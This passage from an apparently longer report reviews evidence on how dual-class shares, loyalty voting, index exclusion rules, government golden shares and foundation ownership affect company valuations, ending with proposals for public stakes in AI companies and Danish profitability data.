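If Gompers, Ishii and Metrick are right, the penalty is a lower price, so founders receive less when they sell. If Anderson and colleagues are right and the extra return is compensation for risk, the company also has a higher cost of equity, and the penalty is heavy. In the earlier example, raising the required return from 8% to 10.5% cuts the share price by a third, from 100 to 66.7. Reeb puts the usual valuation discount at 15–20%. That figure probably covers whole companies, including debt, so the discount on the shares alone would be somewhat larger. Even so, it seems unlikely that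 all 2.5 points of extra return reflect a lasting rise in what investors require.

Some of the high returns could have come about because investors expected families to treat them worse than they did, and earned more as they learned otherwise. In that case, the shares had been too cheap. Reeb's evidence against this is that family companies did worse than others, by 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points, when their industries were in trouble. Investors normally want extra return for shares that do badly in bad times, so the high returns could be compensation for that risk. Reeb accepts that this doesn't rule out mispricing entirely, and Adams and Ferreira note that founders' skill could also produce high returns.

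There is little sign that investors refuse to buy dual-class shares. Reeb reports that institutions held 2.9 percentage points more of the freely traded shares at dual-class companies than at others, and that both index and non-index funds held more. Dual-class companies also don't seem to have trouble raising money. Howell (2017), cited by Adams and Ferreira, found that they made up 12% of US IPOs from 2003 to 2013 and raised 28% of the money. Larger companies are more likely to have two share classes, so these figures can't show how much the dual-class companies would have raised with one. None of these studies measured what lenders charge.

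### Giving up the extra votes

A controller can end a dual-class structure by merging the classes into one with one vote per share, a step called unification. Investors usually welcome it at older companies. Kim and colleagues studied 61 unification announcements between 1976 and 2018. Shares rose by about 4.9% relative to the market over seven days at companies that had been public for more than 12 years, but barely moved at younger ones. Smart and colleagues, however, found abnormal returns of 5 to 6% around the event at 37 companies that unified within five years of their IPO.

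Share prices react in nearly the opposite way when companies adopt dual-class shares rather than drop them. Young companies' shares rose by 2.9% when they announced the adoption, while older companies' shares fell slightly.

Studies disagree about what happens to q after unification. Cremers and colleagues found that it rose by 0.14 on average in the year of the change. Kim and colleagues found that it fell relative to companies that kept two classes, and was 0.67 lower four to seven years later. The first figure measures a change over one year, while the second is a comparison with other companies over several years. The companies that kept two classes may also have been the more successful ones, which would make those that unified look worse. Even so, it is odd that share prices rise when older companies announce unification, yet the average company's q then falls behind. The paper's sample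 of announcements is much smaller than its sample of unifications.

Only 124 of the 695 dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues followed, or 18%, had unified their share classes within nine years of their IPO. Unification was most common between the fourth and sixth years, so the rate was already falling when the average discount appeared.

The controller's incentives explain most of this. Suppose unification would add 5% to the value of a $1 billion company. A controller with a 35% stake would gain $17.5 million but give up a secure job and the other benefits of control. After selling down to 10%, the same controller would gain only $5 million. As the stake shrinks, the controller, who must agree to unification, has less reason to do so, even though it becomes more valuable to outside shareholders.

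Parent companies are more willing than founders to unify share classes. In the data of Field and Lowry (2022), which Adams and Ferreira summarize, 30% of dual-class companies that a parent had partly sold off unified within five years, compared with 6% of similar dual-class companies without a parent. Investors may therefore welcome unifications partly because a parent is letting go of a subsidiary, and their reaction is weak evidence of what would happen if a founder gave up control.

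One proposed remedy is a sunset clause, a charter rule that ends the extra votes after a date or an event. Cremers and colleagues think their results support a shareholder vote on the structure at least seven years after the IPO. Kim and colleagues are more doubtful, having found that q did not change when companies with a sunset clause unified. They suggest that founders who expect to lose control never make the extra effort. Kim and Michaely found in 2019 that about two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset clause, but that most of these clauses took effect only if the controller sold or transferred shares, which the controller can avoid doing.

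### Founders with bargaining power

Dual-class shares have become much more common despite the discount at older companies. Adams and Ferreira estimate that about 35% of US IPOs in 2025 had them, up from about 10% in 2000, while Kim and colleagues put the share at over 40%. Much of the gap probably arises because Adams and Ferreira exclude umbrella partnerships, which Kim and colleagues do not list among their exclusions. In these structures, the earlier owners keep their stake in a partnership beneath the listed company, usually for tax reasons, and vote through a separate class of share. Without any exclusions, Adams and Ferreira's figure peaks near 60% in 2020–21, when many shell companies with several share classes went public to buy other businesses.

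Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov (2022) attribute the rise in dual-class IPOs to founders' bargaining power. In their sample of nearly 6,000 US IPOs from 1994 to 2019, founder-controlled companies accounted for almost all of the increase. Dual-class companies controlled by founders went from 3% of IPOs in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, while the share with other kinds of controller stayed flat.

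They argue that a founder who can raise money privately doesn't need to go public and can therefore demand better terms for doing so. Founders were more likely to keep control when private funds had more money left to invest in their industry and when more late-stage venture capital was available. After 2006, the spread of cloud computing let software and web companies start with much less capital, and those companies became markedly more likely to go public under a founder's control. Companies that had needed more rounds of venture funding were less likely to do so, which also fits this argument, since each round gives investors another chance to negotiate.

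If this account is right, some of the early premium may come from investors' demand for these companies rather than from their voting structure. A founder's penalty for keeping control may also be almost nothing when capital is plentiful but large when it is scarce.

However, bargaining power doesn't explain why founders use it to get more votes when, as Adams and Ferreira point out, they could have asked for a higher price. They may want control to take private benefits, or because they know something about the company that investors don't. Field and Lowry favour the first explanation, partly because mutual funds were less likely to support the directors of dual-class companies in elections. Aggarwal and colleagues leave the question open.

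### Why the evidence remains inconclusive

Adams and Ferreira reviewed this literature in 2008 and thought it didn't show that separating votes from cash-flow rights destroys value. In September 2026 they reached much the same conclusion about the newer work, writing that the empirical link between dual-class shares and company value "remains tenuous and uncertain".

Studies disagree partly because they cover different companies. Smart and colleagues found a discount at the IPO, while Cremers and colleagues found a premium, but Smart and colleagues studied the 1990s, when there were fewer founder-led technology companies. Results for the wedge, the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership, often depend on how much insiders own, with little separate effect from their votes. Family control makes the comparisons harder still.

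Adams and Ferreira also think that researchers have focused too much on founders who use their votes to keep their jobs. In their data on IPOs from 2000 to 2025, chief executives of dual-class companies could expect to hold the job for 6.2 of the first ten years after listing, compared with 6.5 at single-class companies, a difference that could be due to chance. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) studied 79 dual-class companies and found that boards there replaced chief executives about as often as boards at other companies did. Chief executives of the dual-class companies still lasted longer, because those companies were half as likely to be acquired.

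These results weaken the usual explanation for a discount but don't rule it out. A founder can step down as chief executive and keep the votes. A founder can also take private benefits without staying especially long, as Adams and Ferreira acknowledge.

Their review discusses Kim and Michaely's 2019 paper but not its 2026 successor, which follows companies through a change of share structure. The 2026 results are therefore harder to attribute to differences between companies, and they make a temporary gain from dual-class shares more believable. The newer paper's main weakness is that many of the switches took place in the 1980s, when established companies were trying to fend off takeovers. Since 1994, US exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes, so researchers are unlikely to get many new cases.

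## What happened when laws and index rules changed voting rights

Studying rules imposed from outside avoids many, but seldom all, of the problems with studying companies that chose their own voting structures. Companies can often choose how to respond to a rule, and governments sometimes own shares in the companies their rules affect.

Researchers can estimate how investors value voting rights by studying the whole market, rather than individual companies, when rules change. A share's price reflects the chance that managers will later weaken its votes. If investors see a 20% chance of a change that would cost them 10% of the company's value, the shares trade 2% lower, and a rule that prevents the change should raise them by about 2%. In *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025) studied several regulatory events that made dual-class shares more or less likely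 in the United States. Risk-adjusted returns rose when dual-class shares became less likely and fell when they became more likely.

Despite the average result, investors seemed to favour dual-class shares at well-governed companies that do a lot of research, so Lel and colleagues argue against a general ban. Their method depends on how the entire market moved on a few occasions, so unrelated news at those times is a serious worry.

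### Belgium's asterisks

Belgium tried to curb unequal voting rights with publicity in 1930 and a ban in 1934. These rights had spread quickly after a Brussels court accepted them in 1926. Willems's *Multiple Voting Right (MV) in the General Meeting of shareholders in Belgium* reports that 94 companies adopted them in 1928 and another 88 in 1929. By then, companies with unequal votes accounted for almost half the capital on the Brussels exchange. On average, the shares with extra votes represented 3.9% of a company's capital but carried 48.2% of its votes, and their owners had often paid in only a fifth of the shares' nominal value.

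Some critics blamed these shares for the fall in prices after the Wall Street crash. From 24 March 1930, the Brussels exchange marked the companies' names in its official price list with one asterisk if they had had unequal votes since their formation and two if they had introduced them later. In October 1934 the government abolished unequal votes by royal decree, using special powers from parliament, and gave companies two years to comply.

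Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) studied how share prices reacted to both events. The table combines their results, as summarized by Adams and Ferreira, with Willems's count of companies.

| When the company adopted unequal votes | Companies in March 1930 | Reaction to the asterisks | Reaction to abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At formation | 38 | None | Slightly negative |
| Later | 120 | Strongly negative | Positive |

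This is roughly what one would expect from Jensen and Meckling's argument about who pays, since many shareholders of the late adopters had bought at full price and abolition restored something they had lost.

The slight fall in share price at the 38 companies is harder to explain. Abolition gave their ordinary shareholders more power at no cost, so the price should have risen unless investors thought the controllers were useful. A company that writes mission protection into its charter at the start looks more like one of these 38 than one of the 120, which is mildly encouraging for founders. But Adams and Ferreira point out that shares affected by the same law tend to move together, and the study doesn't allow for this, so the slight fall could easily be chance. They also doubt that early and late adopters in Belgium correspond neatly to young and old companies elsewhere.

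The asterisks only repeated what was in each company's charter, so it is also odd that they had any effect. Willems says ordinary shareholders often had trouble finding out whether a company had unequal votes, so the asterisks may have been news to many of them. Bad publicity alone might also explain the effect. *Public Debate and Stock Prices* (Braggion and Giannetti, 2013) examined a public argument over limited-vote shares in 1950s Britain and found that negative press coverage went with a wider price gap between voting and limited-vote shares, even when the coverage contained no new facts about the companies.

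The Belgian government soon found that the ban had ended the state's majority in some companies. In 1936 ministers proposed an exemption for shares that the state or its colonies held, but the final decree kept it only for the colonies' shares.

### Double votes by default in France

The French government had a similar interest when it changed the law in 2014. French companies could already issue loyalty shares, which gain a second vote once the same shareholder has held them for two years. The Florange Act, named after a town where the steelmaker ArcelorMittal was closing blast furnaces, made these the default for listed companies from April 2016. To keep one vote per share, a company needed a two-thirds majority at a shareholder meeting.

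If shareholders can bargain easily, changing a default shouldn't matter much, because they will vote to restore the arrangement they prefer. Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste (2018), in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, tested this on 104 of the most heavily traded French companies, 45 of which had one vote per share when the law passed. Shareholders at 31 of the 45 voted to keep it, with 97.4% support on average. The other 14 moved to double votes. Seven of those held no vote because a large shareholder could obviously block the proposal, and at the other seven the proposal fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

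The French state held shares in most of the 14 companies. Before the law, a shareholder who wanted double votes had to win over two-thirds of the votes cast. Afterwards, that shareholder needed only a third to stop the company from opting out. Turnout at the seven failed votes averaged 63%, so holders of about 21% of all votes could block the proposal. The state spent €1.23 billion on extra Renault shares to block the company's opt-out, against the wishes of its board. The advantage then tends to become permanent, because if no one else qualifies for double votes, a shareholder with just over a fifth of the shares has just over a third of the votes, enough to block any later attempt to return to single votes.

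Becht and colleagues found that the companies that moved to double votes had the lowest valuations in the sample, but this was already true before the law took effect. In March 2014 their average Tobin's q was 1.11, compared with 1.41 at the companies that would keep one vote per share and 1.65 at those that already had loyalty shares. Becht and colleagues concluded that the presence of the state mattered more to investors than the voting rules did.

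Bourveau, Brochet and Garel found a penalty after the law. In *The Capital Market Consequences of Tenure-Based Voting Rights* (2022), they report that companies that took double votes by default lost long-term foreign institutional investors, while insiders and families came to own more. These companies' shares also did significantly worse than those of companies that rejected double votes. In an earlier draft, *The Effect of Tenure-Based Voting Rights on Stock Market Attractiveness* (2018), they estimated that the companies' cost of capital had risen, especially where there was a large shareholder. The weaker share performance is compatible with a higher cost of capital, since a rise in the cost of capital first lowers the share price.

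However, *Encouraging long-term shareholders*, by Belot, Ginglinger and Starks, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the same law. Share prices reacted negatively at companies that opted out and positively at companies that newly adopted double votes. The disagreement may come partly from timing, since the immediate market reaction can differ from later returns. Companies also weren't assigned to these groups at random. They usually ended up with double votes because a powerful shareholder wanted them, and investors may have been judging that shareholder. I think Florange is fairly good evidence that foreign institutions dislike insiders gaining more control, but weak evidence about the size of any share-price discount.

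Any shareholder can earn the second vote that loyalty shares offer, but only by having their name on the company's own register. Becht (2024), in *Loyalty Voting Structures*, says that institutions often find this impossible. The extra votes therefore go mostly to insiders, much as they do with dual-class shares. The Florange Act also did not make shareholders more patient, although its supporters had hoped it would. Becht and colleagues found no significant difference in average holding periods between companies with and without loyalty shares, before or after the law.

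There is less sign of harm where adoption has been voluntary. Italy let companies opt in to loyalty shares in 2014. About a fifth of listed companies did so, and *Bolstering Family Control* found no evidence that their shareholders lost money. Belgian companies have been less interested. Vos and Monnens (2025) counted 14 on the Brussels exchange that had adopted loyalty votes since 2019, three of which have since left the exchange.

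### How index rules remove buyers

Index compilers can't change a company's voting rights, but they can exclude it from an index, so that funds tracking the index don't buy its shares. Suppose those funds would normally own a fifth of a $10 billion company. If the compiler excludes it, other investors have to hold another $2 billion of its shares, and the price must fall until they are willing to do so. The price will fall less if they see the shares as a close substitute for others they could own.

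In July 2017, a few months after Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, two large index providers changed their rules. S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped adding companies with multiple share classes to the S&P Composite 1500, which includes the S&P 500, although existing members could stay. FTSE Russell decided to require that public shareholders hold at least 5% of a company's votes. MSCI consulted investors for ten months, then kept the rules for its main indices and offered a separate series for investors who wanted to take voting rights into account.

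Kim, Matos and Xu (2018), in *Multi-Class Shares Around the World*, found that shares in the few US companies with extreme voting structures that the FTSE Russell rule affected fell by about 1% on the news. A company selling $1 billion of new shares would raise about $10 million less at the lower price. The estimate comes from a handful of companies on one occasion, so the true effect could be two or three times as large.

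S&P dropped its rule in April 2023, less than six years after adopting it, and new companies with several share classes can join its indices again. Investors use a broad index to own the whole market, and an index that excludes companies with unequal votes resembles the market less as more large companies choose that structure. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, made this argument to MSCI in 2018. It favoured one share, one vote, but thought policymakers should set governance standards and index providers should reflect what investors can buy.

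A minimum share of votes in public hands can still be hard to meet when a very large company sells a small part of itself. SpaceX raised more than $85 billion in its IPO at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Adams and Ferreira, so it sold just under 5% of the company. Elon Musk's share of the votes implies that the newly sold shares carry only about 1% of them, and that all the one-vote shares together carry about 10%. Under a 5% minimum like FTSE Russell's, such a company's eligibility for the index depends on how many of its employees' and early investors' shares count as freely traded.

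### What large investors want

The 2017 index rules followed lobbying by institutions that could not easily sell their shares. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents US pension funds, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to bar companies from keeping unequal voting rights for more than seven years after listing. Seven years is also the point at which Cremers and colleagues found that the early premium turns into a discount. Kim, Matos and Xu suggest that these investors favor index rules because a single fund has little influence over any one company, while the threat of exclusion affects every founder who plans to list.

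Proxy advisers, the firms that advise funds on how to vote, take a similar position. One of them, Institutional Shareholder Services, recommended one vote per share in all seven of the French votes that failed. In 2026, Sonnenfeld and Tian, who defend dual-class shares, complained that many proxy advisers treat one share, one vote as "a holy grail" (quoted in Adams and Ferreira).

It is less clear that investors act on these views when they buy. Across 45 countries from 2001 to 2016, Kim, Matos and Xu found that institutions held smaller stakes in companies with unequal voting rights than in similar companies without them. Reeb found the reverse in the United States, but counted only freely traded shares. If insiders own 40% of a company and institutions own 70% of the rest, institutions own 42% of the whole, so both findings could be true of the same company.

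Kim, Matos and Xu also found that companies with unequal votes had lower valuations relative to others when institutions owned more. On average, they found no discount in the United States and a discount of about 4% elsewhere, mostly due to Brazil, Canada and Germany. They found no discount in the Nordic countries, where companies with unequal votes make up most of the stock market. Investors there may be used to the arrangement, or may trust local law to protect them.

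### Europe loosens its rules

Governments have mostly moved toward allowing unequal votes. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reports that 60% of the jurisdictions it tracks now let companies issue shares with different voting power, up from 44% in 2020. In 2023, Germany again allowed stock corporations to issue multiple-vote shares if their articles of association provide for them.

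The European Union has followed with a narrower measure, Directive 2024/2810, which member states had until 5 December 2026 to write into national law. It requires them to allow multiple-vote shares at companies that want to join a multilateral trading facility, a type of market that smaller companies often use. Each country can still decide whether to allow these shares on its main exchanges. *Multiple Voting Shares in Europe* calls the directive a step in the right direction, but argues that the EU should have allowed such shares at all listed companies.

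The directive leaves much to national governments. Belgium's 1934 ban on multiple voting shares, for example, still applied to listed companies in December 2025, Vos and Monnens report. Lexgo's *Multiple Voting Shares in Belgian Listed Companies* (2025) describes a reform that a working group proposed earlier that year.

The directive also revives something like the Belgian asterisk. Market operators and investment firms must mark the shares of companies with multiple-vote structures, and the companies must disclose who holds multiple-vote shares carrying more than 5% of the votes, according to Kinstellar's *Multiple Voting Rights*. If the Belgian results carry over, the mark should cost these companies little, because they will have had unequal votes from the day they joined the market.

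The directive may be less useful than it sounds for founders who want to protect a mission. According to Mondaq's *The Listing Act*, it doesn't cover loyalty shares, non-voting shares or shares with veto rights, so a company that wants to give a foundation or a state a veto over a sale still depends on national law.

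## Golden shares: a veto without ownership

A golden share separates control from ownership more sharply than dual-class shares do, because its holder may own nothing else in the company. It is usually a single share without ordinary votes. The company's charter or a law lists the decisions that need the holder's consent, typically a takeover, a move of the headquarters or the sale of important assets.

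The holder of a golden share with a short list of vetoes can block a few decisions but can't make the company do anything. It can't dismiss the chief executive, set a budget or cancel a product. A body that elects most of the directors can bring about all of these, so Anthropic's trust, which holds a special class of shares, has much more control than the holder of a narrow veto. Investors can mostly ignore a narrow veto until a decision it covers comes up.

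Ordinary shareholders are likely to lose the most when the holder of a golden share vetoes a takeover, because bidders usually pay well above the market price. Suppose investors see a one-in-three chance that someone will eventually offer 30% more than the market price, and expect the holder to refuse half of such offers. The expected loss is 1/3 × 30% × 1/2, or 5% of the share price, and somewhat less after discounting for the wait. If the holder would accept any reasonable bidder, the expected loss is close to zero.

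The more decisions a golden share's holder can veto, the closer the holder comes to running the company. Bortolotti and Faccio's *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2008) describes how much these rights vary. The usual British version stopped any investor from holding 15% or more of the votes, and let the government speak but not vote at shareholder meetings. At the French defence company Thomson-CSF, the government's representative could veto any board resolution. Even a veto over a few decisions can give its holder influence over others, since a holder who can block a sale can ask for something else in return for allowing it.

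### Governments that sold companies but kept a veto

The British government made golden shares common in the 1980s, when it sold state-owned utilities, telephone networks and defence companies to private investors. Other European governments copied the idea. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study funded by the European Commission, cites a 2004 survey that found such rights at 141 companies in the EU, even after governments had given many of them up.

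Bortolotti and Faccio were able to obtain sale documents for 104 companies that governments in wealthy countries had privatized before 1997. At the end of 1996, 62.5% of these companies had a golden share, broadly defined to include simple caps on how much any one investor may own. Only 39% gave the government special powers, such as a veto or the right to appoint directors. Golden shares were somewhat more common where the state was no longer the largest shareholder, which suggests that governments used them as a substitute for owning shares. The British government held less than 10% of the votes in every company it had privatized but had golden shares in 85% of them.

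### The EU Court's objection

From 2000 onward, the EU Court of Justice struck down most of the golden shares it reviewed because they restricted the free movement of capital between member states. ECGI's *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* counts 18 rulings up to 2013, in which only two arrangements survived. One was a narrow Belgian veto over energy companies, which the companies could challenge in court.

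The Court often accepted a government's aim but not its methods. Portugal held about a quarter of the electricity company Energias de Portugal, and its special rights let it veto changes to the company's rules and replace directors. Portugal argued that these rights would protect the energy supply in a war or other crisis but, Courthouse News reports, did not explain how.

According to the Court, such rights deter investors from other countries even if they treat foreigners and locals alike and the government never uses them. Oxera explains that the rights directly affect investors who want control. If those investors stay away, small shareholders lose the chance to sell to them at a premium, which averages 20 to 40% in the studies Oxera reviews. The Court inferred the deterrent effect from the terms of the rights. It didn't need to show that any share price had fallen, so its rulings are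 not evidence of how large a discount investors demand.

The best-known case concerned Volkswagen, where the veto came from a law and a block of shares instead of a golden share. Under a 1960 law, no shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, and the German federal government and the state of Lower Saxony could each appoint members of the supervisory board. Major decisions needed more than 80% of the votes, compared with the usual German threshold of 75%. Lower Saxony owned about 20% of the voting shares, so it could block these decisions alone.

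The Court ruled against the law in 2007. Germany then removed the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% threshold. The Commission sued again, and the Court dismissed that case in 2013. Lower Saxony still has its veto, but has to own a fifth of the voting shares to keep it.

### What share prices show

The clearest evidence on share prices comes from Britain, where the government held golden shares in 12 regional electricity companies and ten water companies. The golden shares stopped any investor from controlling 15% or more of the votes and were due to expire five years after privatization. Oxera measured abnormal returns around the main events.

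| Date | News | Target's share price | Other companies in the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 1994 | First bid for an electricity company, Northern Electric | +10% | +6.6% |
| 14 February 1995 | Government clears that bid without a competition inquiry | +11.6% | +4% |
| 6 March 1995 | First bid for a water company, Northumbrian Water | +18% | about +3% |
| 31 March 1995 | Golden shares in the electricity companies expire | No bid | No reaction |

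Share prices did not move when the golden shares expired, because investors had known the date for years. They moved when bids arrived. Within two years buyers had taken over or merged with 11 of the 12 electricity companies, so the golden shares had plainly been keeping bidders out.

The cost of the golden shares to shareholders is harder to estimate. The gains in the table show only how much investors raised their estimates of takeover profits, because earlier prices already allowed for some bids after 1995. Northern Electric had also announced a 30% rise in its interim dividend two days before the first bid. Buyers also had an unusual reason to pay high prices, because the regulator had been letting the companies earn large profits. When he said on 7 March that he might tighten price controls, electricity shares fell by an average of 16% in a day. An ordinary company would probably lose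 less from a ban on takeovers than these companies did.

Oxera also studied six companies in countries that the Commission was taking to court. Their shares showed no consistent reaction to the rulings or to the end of the special rights. BAA, which owned Heathrow airport, rose after the Court ruled against the British golden share in 2003, but the gain had disappeared 20 trading days later. Portugal Telecom fell on the day of its ruling, when investors were also worried about an election in Brazil. The lack of a consistent reaction is weak evidence, since these cases had often lasted years and investors could predict the results.

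One of the six cases showed a clear rise, at the Portuguese cement company Cimpor, after a bidder made an offer conditional on the government giving up its special rights. Four of the companies did somewhat worse than similar companies elsewhere, mainly on measures such as output per worker, while Cimpor and BAA did better.

Two larger studies reached different results. Boardman and Laurin (2000), whose results Oxera summarizes, followed 99 privatizations between 1980 and 1995. Over the first three years, shares in companies with a golden share returned 53 to 62 percentage points less than shares in comparable companies. That is a very large effect for a veto that governments rarely used. The British electricity and water companies, which all had golden shares, returned 116% and 76% over the same period, so the estimate must depend heavily on the adjustments for country and industry. Low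 returns after the sale would also mean that buyers had paid too much rather than demanded a discount.

In *Reluctant privatization*, Bortolotti and Faccio (2006) found that special powers such as a veto made no significant difference to a privatized company's market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of its shares divided by the value of its equity in the accounts. They compared 141 privatized companies with private ones of similar size, mostly in the same country and industry, from 1996 to 2000. The privatized companies had lower ratios on average. The later journal version covers how governments kept control and leaves out the valuation tests.

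This study could easily have missed a modest discount. In 2000, the average ratio of companies the state still controlled was 0.48 below that of their private matches, and the average for the other privatized companies was 0.68 below. Neither gap was statistically significant, and the 5% discount in the earlier example would lower a ratio of 2 by only 0.1.

They also found that companies in which the state held more votes had higher valuations, and they suggest that investors expected the state to rescue these companies. Governments bailed out about 14% of the companies in which they were the largest shareholder and about 7% of the others, but these percentages come from only 13 bailouts, seven in the first group and six in the second.

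Nobody has good evidence on how markets react to the creation of golden shares, because governments usually created them before selling the company, when it had no share price.

### The US Steel share

In June 2025 the US government obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition for letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it, a rare step in the United States. According to the Commerce Secretary's description of the main powers, reported in Fortune (2025), US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, move production or jobs abroad, close factories, or cut or delay its planned investments. Newsio (2025) adds that the company needs consent to cut base salaries through 2030 or buy competing US businesses. Beyond these veto powers, the president can appoint a director.

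The holder is also unusual. The Associated Press's *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) reports that the powers belong to Donald Trump himself and pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments when his term ends. The president of the steelworkers' union said Trump had assumed "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

US Steel's shareholders apparently lost nothing because of the golden share. They received $55 a share in cash, or about $14.1 billion in total. Nippon had agreed to that price in December 2023, when it was about 40% above the market price and nobody was discussing a golden share. Any cost of the veto therefore fell on Nippon, which still chose to complete the purchase. That puts some limit on how much Nippon expected the veto to cost, but not a very informative one, because Nippon had long wanted the company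 and had already promised to invest billions.

Within three months, Trump used the golden share to stop US Steel's planned shutdown of its plant in Granite City, Illinois (Paoli 2025). In November, he named William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, to exercise the share's powers (Trump 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Kimmitt can veto plant closures and relocations, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U. S. Steel Golden Share* (2025). No event study can measure the cost of these decisions, because US Steel is now a subsidiary of Nippon and its shares no longer trade.

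### Why a mission veto is different

Voters, unions and foreign rivals can all affect how a government uses a veto. The decision to keep the Granite City plant open, for example, had more to do with jobs than with whether the company was well run. Investors have to guess what future governments will want. A foundation or trust that holds a veto to protect a mission has narrower interests, and its charter can define the veto's purpose. Investors should find its decisions easier to predict, and so should discount the company's shares less.

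That advantage depends on the wording. US Steel's golden share also has a written list of powers, but the list doesn't specify the grounds on which the president may refuse. A charter that let trustees block a sale "to protect the mission" would leave almost as much to their judgement. If the charter instead set a specific test, such as whether the buyer had accepted certain safety rules, shareholders could estimate the chance of a refusal and might be able to challenge one in court. The Belgian veto survived for similar reasons.

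In other respects a mission veto could cost investors more than a golden share. A state that keeps some control over a company may rescue it, so the lack of a discount at privatized companies may partly reflect help that a trust with no money couldn't provide. The golden shares in the British electricity and water companies were due to expire after five years, but a mission veto usually has no end date. And a government mostly wants to stop foreign takeovers and plant closures, which come up only now and then, while a mission-holder might want to stop a company from releasing its main product.

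The Australian shipbuilder Austal is a closer comparison. In 2025 it set up what ECGI calls a "self-imposed golden share" for the Australian government, with veto rights over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary and an option to buy the subsidiary if control of the company changes. Austal used the veto as a defence against unwanted buyers, much as a founder with a mission might. One company's experience is weak evidence of how much investors generally penalize such arrangements.

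### Proposals for AI companies

The Chinese government has held golden shares in two companies that develop AI models, Alibaba and Tencent, since 2023, according to ECGI. In the United States, the prominent proposals of 2026 would give the government equity in AI companies instead.

In June, President Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says Anthropic was not taking part. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested the government take a 5% stake in each of the leading AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would claim 50% of every "systemically important"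 company in the industry, from AI developers to chip makers, and pay the proceeds to Americans each year.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits of those stakes. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government ownership and central control of AI.

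A small equity stake gives the government money but little power, which is nearly the opposite of a golden share. If a company worth $1 trillion gave the government 5% of its shares, the other shareholders would immediately lose $50 billion, and the government would have too few votes to block anything. A veto that investors expected to reduce the company's value by 1% would cost shareholders $10 billion and could stop a sale or a move abroad. A 50% stake would cost them half the company and, if the shares had ordinary votes, could bring the government close to control of the board.

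*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) compares ways for the government to own parts of AI companies, based on whether each would distribute the gains from AI and whether it would strengthen public oversight. A golden share could help only with oversight.

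## Foundation-owned companies: how control works and how they perform

An industrial foundation has much more power than the holder of a golden share because it controls most of the votes and can replace the company's directors. Some foundations have been in control for so long (Carlsberg's since 1882) that researchers have decades of accounts and share prices to study.

### From a founder's gift to control of the votes

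A company becomes foundation-owned when its founder, often one without a willing heir, donates its shares to a new foundation and can't take them back. The founder also writes a charter that sets out the foundation's purpose. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, explains that the charitable part of that purpose is typically to support research, art or social projects. Under its charter, the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker, puts the company first and gives to good causes from whatever profits remain.

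A board of directors runs the foundation, and shareholders can't vote its members out. The members usually choose their own successors, although at Carlsberg the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints them. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) found that foundation directors earned about $13,600 a year on average, roughly a third of what directors of other listed Danish companies earned, and received no shares or bonuses.

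Nobody owns the foundation or is entitled to whatever is left after it pays its bills, so nobody can demand that it sell the company and hand over the proceeds.

Many foundations keep control through dual-class shares. At Carlsberg and at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, A shares carry ten times as many votes as B shares, and the foundation holds all or nearly all of the A shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the company's capital and 77% of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation has roughly 30% of the capital and three-quarters of the votes, after a charter change let it own less than half of the company.

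The foundation's income comes from dividends. If Novo Nordisk pays out 100, the foundation receives 28 to spend on grants or save, and the other shareholders receive 72. The foundation's grants therefore cost the other shareholders nothing. A foundation that wants more money for research needs the company to pay everyone a higher dividend, so it has a reason to care about profits. Other shareholders can still lose if the foundation turns down a good merger or keeps an unprofitable factory open.

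In Denmark a government agency approves each foundation's charter and checks that the board keeps to it. The agency can demand information and replace the board, though it rarely does. It has no say in ordinary business decisions, but a foundation needs its approval to change the charter or to take an extraordinary step that might endanger the foundation's purpose. In Germany the states supervise foundations, and a foundation usually may not sell its shares in the company.

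Some German foundations separate voting rights from ownership of equity in a different way. The Robert Bosch foundation owns almost all of the equity in the engineering company Bosch but has no votes, because its home state exempts foundations from tax only if they stay out of management. A separate body controls the company, and is fairly similar to a trust that elects directors but has no claim on profits. However, the parent company isn't listed, so there is no share price from which to judge what investors think of the arrangement.

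### Profits and share prices in Denmark

Thomsen's 1996 study, which drew on the 300 largest Danish companies outside finance, found no significant difference in profitability or sales growth between foundation-owned companies and others, despite the theoretical case against foundation control. The foundation-owned companies earned more on each sale but had lower sales per krone of assets. They also relied less on debt and had steadier earnings.

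Hansmann and Thomsen compare those results with results from two later periods. The table shows average return on equity, which is yearly profit divided by the shareholders' equity in the accounts.

| Period | Widely held | Family-owned | Foundation-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | 10.9% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 9.1% | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| 2003–2008 | 12.7% (all listed companies) | included at left | 11.1% |

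None of these gaps is statistically significant. Accounting profits also can't show whether investors pay less for the shares.

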